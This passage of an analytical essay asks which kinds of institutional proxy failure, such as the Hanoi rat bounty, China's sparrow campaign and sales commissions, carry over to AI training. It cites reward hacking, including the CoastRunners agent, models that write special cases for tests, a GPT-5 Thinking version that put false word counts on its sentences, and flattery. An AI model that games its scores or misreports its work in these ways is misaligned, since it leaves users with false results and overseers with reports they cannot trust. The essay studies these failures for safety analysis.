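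Jonathan Bartlett complains in his commentary that John and colleagues offer no objective way to identify goals in nature, which leaves investigators free to assign them as they please. This makes the theory hard to test, since anyone who picks the goal after seeing the outcome can nearly always find a failure. The examples from biology therefore add less to the case about AI than their number suggests. This problem is smaller for a trained system, because its developer can write down what the model is for, and how to judge it, before training begins.

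### Whether failure needs a conflict of interest

In his commentary on John and colleagues, the psychologist Bruce Burns compares proxies with mental shortcuts. Someone who judges how common an event is by how easily examples come to mind is using a proxy. The shortcut can mislead, for instance after heavy news coverage, but it doesn't get worse with use. Burns suggests this is because a person's memory has no aims that conflict with the person's own. In Hanoi, by contrast, officials wanted fewer rats and residents wanted an income. He concludes that overseers may do better to align the two sides' goals than to look for a better proxy.

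A serious objection to treating Hanoi as a precedent for AI is that the rat catchers had an interest of their own before the bounty existed, while the program steering a boat in a video game has none. If inversion required such an interest, most of the historical cases would not be evidence about training.

Reward hacking doesn't require a system with aims of its own. Much of it needs only a score with errors in it and a process that favours high scores. When a developer picks the highest-scoring of a hundred answers, the choice can favour one that the reward model overrates, even though the model that wrote the answers gains nothing from it. The CoastRunners agent had no use for points before training, but training on points led it to circle the lagoon. Burns's explanation fits the rat catchers, and it would also fit a trained system that had acquired aims of its own.

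Some causes do seem specific to people. José-Miguel Fernández-Dols, a social psychologist who also comments on John and colleagues, describes an experiment in which participants could misreport a coin toss to get money they didn't deserve. He reports that they did so because the instructions seemed arbitrary, and that nobody gamed the task when the instructions were clear and the procedure was fair. He thinks the people of Hanoi were coping with officials who wanted the impossible, a new France in Asia, and weren't simply greedy. If he is right, part of what went wrong there came from how people regarded their rulers, though training could produce the equivalent of tail-cutting without any such attitude.

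### Proxies that were poor from the start

Jakob Kapeller and colleagues object that many proxies fail without any feedback that widens the gap between proxy and goal. For example, profit is supposed to indicate how well a firm performs. Academic publishers earn margins of 20% to 40%, but they don't pay the researchers who write and review the articles, so profit is a poor measure of what the publishers contribute, whether or not anyone manipulates it. John and colleagues accept the point and distinguish open proxy failure, where the proxy is poor for reasons unrelated to agents pursuing it, from closed proxy failure, where pursuing the proxy makes it worse. They add that relying more heavily on the proxy may help with open failure but tends to worsen closed failure.

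China's campaign against sparrows shows why overseers should be careful with that advice. Dead sparrows were a bad proxy for a good harvest from the start, because sparrows eat insects as well as grain. Nobody had to game the count for the campaign to fail, so the failure was open. Yet pursuing the target harder would have killed more sparrows and lost more grain. The result depended on whether killing another sparrow helped or hurt the harvest, not on anyone's incentives.

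Cases like this one transfer to AI most directly, because the overseer makes the mistake. A developer who rewards the wrong thing will get it from any agent that can produce it, whether or not the agent understands the reward, resents it or has interests of its own.

### An offer and a training signal

A payment gives somebody a reason to act. A Hanoi rat catcher knew about the bounty, wanted the money and could have chosen not to hunt rats. Reinforcement learning instead changes the model after it has acted. John and colleagues cover both when they write that a regulator incentivises agents or selects them, and treat the two as working in much the same way. Bartlett objects that they differ in an important way, because a person can act now for a later benefit, but natural selection can't favour a trait for a benefit that hasn't yet appeared.

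Simple reinforcement learning is closer to natural selection than to human planning. Chen Sheng and Wu Guang could compare rebellion with lateness without having tried either, but the simulated wolf has to hit a rock by chance before training can favour crashing. A language model that reasons before it acts falls somewhere in between. It may work out an exploit on its first attempt, and if the exploit scores well, training makes that kind of reasoning more likely.

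Keeping the measure secret also affects people and trained models differently. David Haig, an evolutionary biologist, suggests in his commentary on John and colleagues that people may strive harder for excellence when they don't know how others will judge their work, because detailed criteria encourage working to rule. A school can keep its exam questions secret for the same reason. Secrecy protects a developer much less, because the model can learn the criteria from its scores. If a reward model overrates long answers, training lengthens the answers even though nobody has told the model that length counts.

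The effects of training can also outlast the scoring. People have no reason to cut off rat tails once a city stops paying for them, but a model that learned in training to write special cases for the tests may keep doing so for its users, when nobody is scoring it. It may have learned only a habit that used to earn high scores, without acquiring a desire for them. It may then keep repeating the habit in situations where a person who cheats for money would look for a new trick. Using the historical cases to predict that a trained system will seek whatever reward is available therefore requires separate evidence that training gave it motives like a rat catcher's.

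### Knowing what was meant

People usually understand what an overseer wants even when they ignore it. The cognitive scientists Tomer Ullman and Sophie Bridgers build their commentary on John and colleagues around deliberate misunderstandings. For example, a landlord asks a tenant to do some weeding, and the tenant, who understands the request, pulls up three weeds and stops. They argue that people in Hanoi probably also understood that a request for rat tails was a request to kill the rats.

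Ullman and Bridgers thought most machines of the time were different. An engineer who reads a loss function, the formula that training minimises, automatically infers the intention behind it, so they may not notice that it rewards something else. The machine only optimises the formula. A parent can close a loophole by telling a child "you know what I mean", but an engineer can't add that to a loss function.

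Language models have weakened this contrast. The version of GPT-5 Thinking that put false word counts on its sentences could still report that it had not met the user's requirement. This doesn't establish that it had detected the failure while writing the labels, since a model may identify an error only when asked. Either way, if false labels score as well as correct sentences and are easier to produce, training favours the false labels, even if the model can explain what is wrong with them.

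Contracts have the same gap between words and intentions, because nobody can write one that covers every situation. Economists call such contracts incomplete. A contract to deliver parcels seldom forbids driving across the customer's lawn, but the driver keeps off it because he knows what customers expect, wants to keep his job and might have to pay for the damage. A robot trained only on parcels delivered per hour has an equally incomplete instruction, and none of these restraints unless its developer supplies them. In this respect the historical cases may understate the risk, because custom, reputation and the courts restrained people whose formal incentives were poor. A model trained on human writing may have picked up some of the same customs, but further training on a narrow score can weaken them, as it did in Jose and Stastny's experiment.

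### How hard training searches

Training can apply more pressure than a payment because a model makes so many attempts. If each attempt has a one in 10,000 chance of finding an exploit, a clerk who handles 2,000 claims has an 18% chance of finding it. A model that makes a million attempts is almost certain to find it, and would find it about 100 times on average even if training didn't make the exploit more likely. John and colleagues expect even random search to find the most efficient way of raising a proxy "sooner or later".

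A large institution can search just as widely. A thousand such clerks make two million attempts, and any clerk who finds a trick can tell the others, as new clerks at Kerr's insurance company learned the rule about paying doubtful claims. The greater difference may be in what keeps agents from using a trick they know. Clerks have consciences, careers and other things to do, and John and colleagues treat such competing aims as constraints on how far people pursue a proxy. In a training run, the constraints are those the model already has and any the developer adds.

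Skill matters as well as the number of attempts. Mihnea Moldoveanu, a management scholar commenting on John and colleagues, describes a salesperson who earns a commission of 10% on her first $1 million of sales in a quarter, 15% on the next million and 20% on anything above that. If she sells $4 million evenly over the year, she earns $400,000. If she arranges for every sale to close in the same quarter, she earns $650,000, although her employer sells no more. The employer can repair that scheme, but it hired her because she knows more about selling than it does, so she can probably find another weakness. Developers likewise want models to do work that the developers can't easily do or check, and their problem becomes more like the employer's as models get better at that work.

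Developers do have advantages that no government has had. A saved copy of the model gives them the baseline that historians have to reconstruct, and they can change the reward and train again from the same point. They can also read the code that computes a score. Reading it would have exposed the reversed sign in OpenAI's GPT-2 run, but it doesn't reveal which answers a learned reward model will overrate.

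Customers also put pressure on developers. A company whose models visibly cheat may lose business, and John and colleagues think this kind of pressure keeps a proxy close to its goal. But it works only on failures that customers notice and dislike. A model that flatters people may keep them as customers longer than one that corrects them, and competition would then make the flattery worse.

### Which mechanisms carry over

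A mechanism carries over if the thing that produced it in the institution is also present in training.

| Institutional case | What produced the failure | Does it carry over to training? |
|---|---|---|
| Teachers paid by test scores | Rewarded and unrewarded work competed for effort | Yes, where improving one quality costs another |
| Rat tails and waste gas | The payment exceeded the cost of a cycle | Yes, if the system finds the cycle |
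| Equal penalties | The worse act cost nothing extra | Yes, wherever a score stops falling as harm grows |
| Punished error reports | Silence cost less than admission | Yes, when admitting doubt or a fault lowers the score |
| Sparrows and heart drugs | The overseer was wrong about cause and effect | Yes, whatever the agent is like |
| Late parents in Haifa | Parents drew conclusions from the fine | Mostly a resemblance |

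Most of these cases are evidence about trained systems because they depend on which behaviour earns more, which is the same for a person and a program. The program still has to try the behaviour during training, and something else in the score may outweigh what it earns. The Haifa case depends instead on what parents believed, whereas professing to approve of cheating did not stop Jose and Stastny's models from becoming misaligned.

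The historical cases therefore help identify where a trained system may go wrong, and they justify expecting some divergence wherever a score doesn't fully capture the goal. They are poor evidence of how likely inversion is in any particular model. The model's developer can test for that directly by comparing the model with the saved copy.
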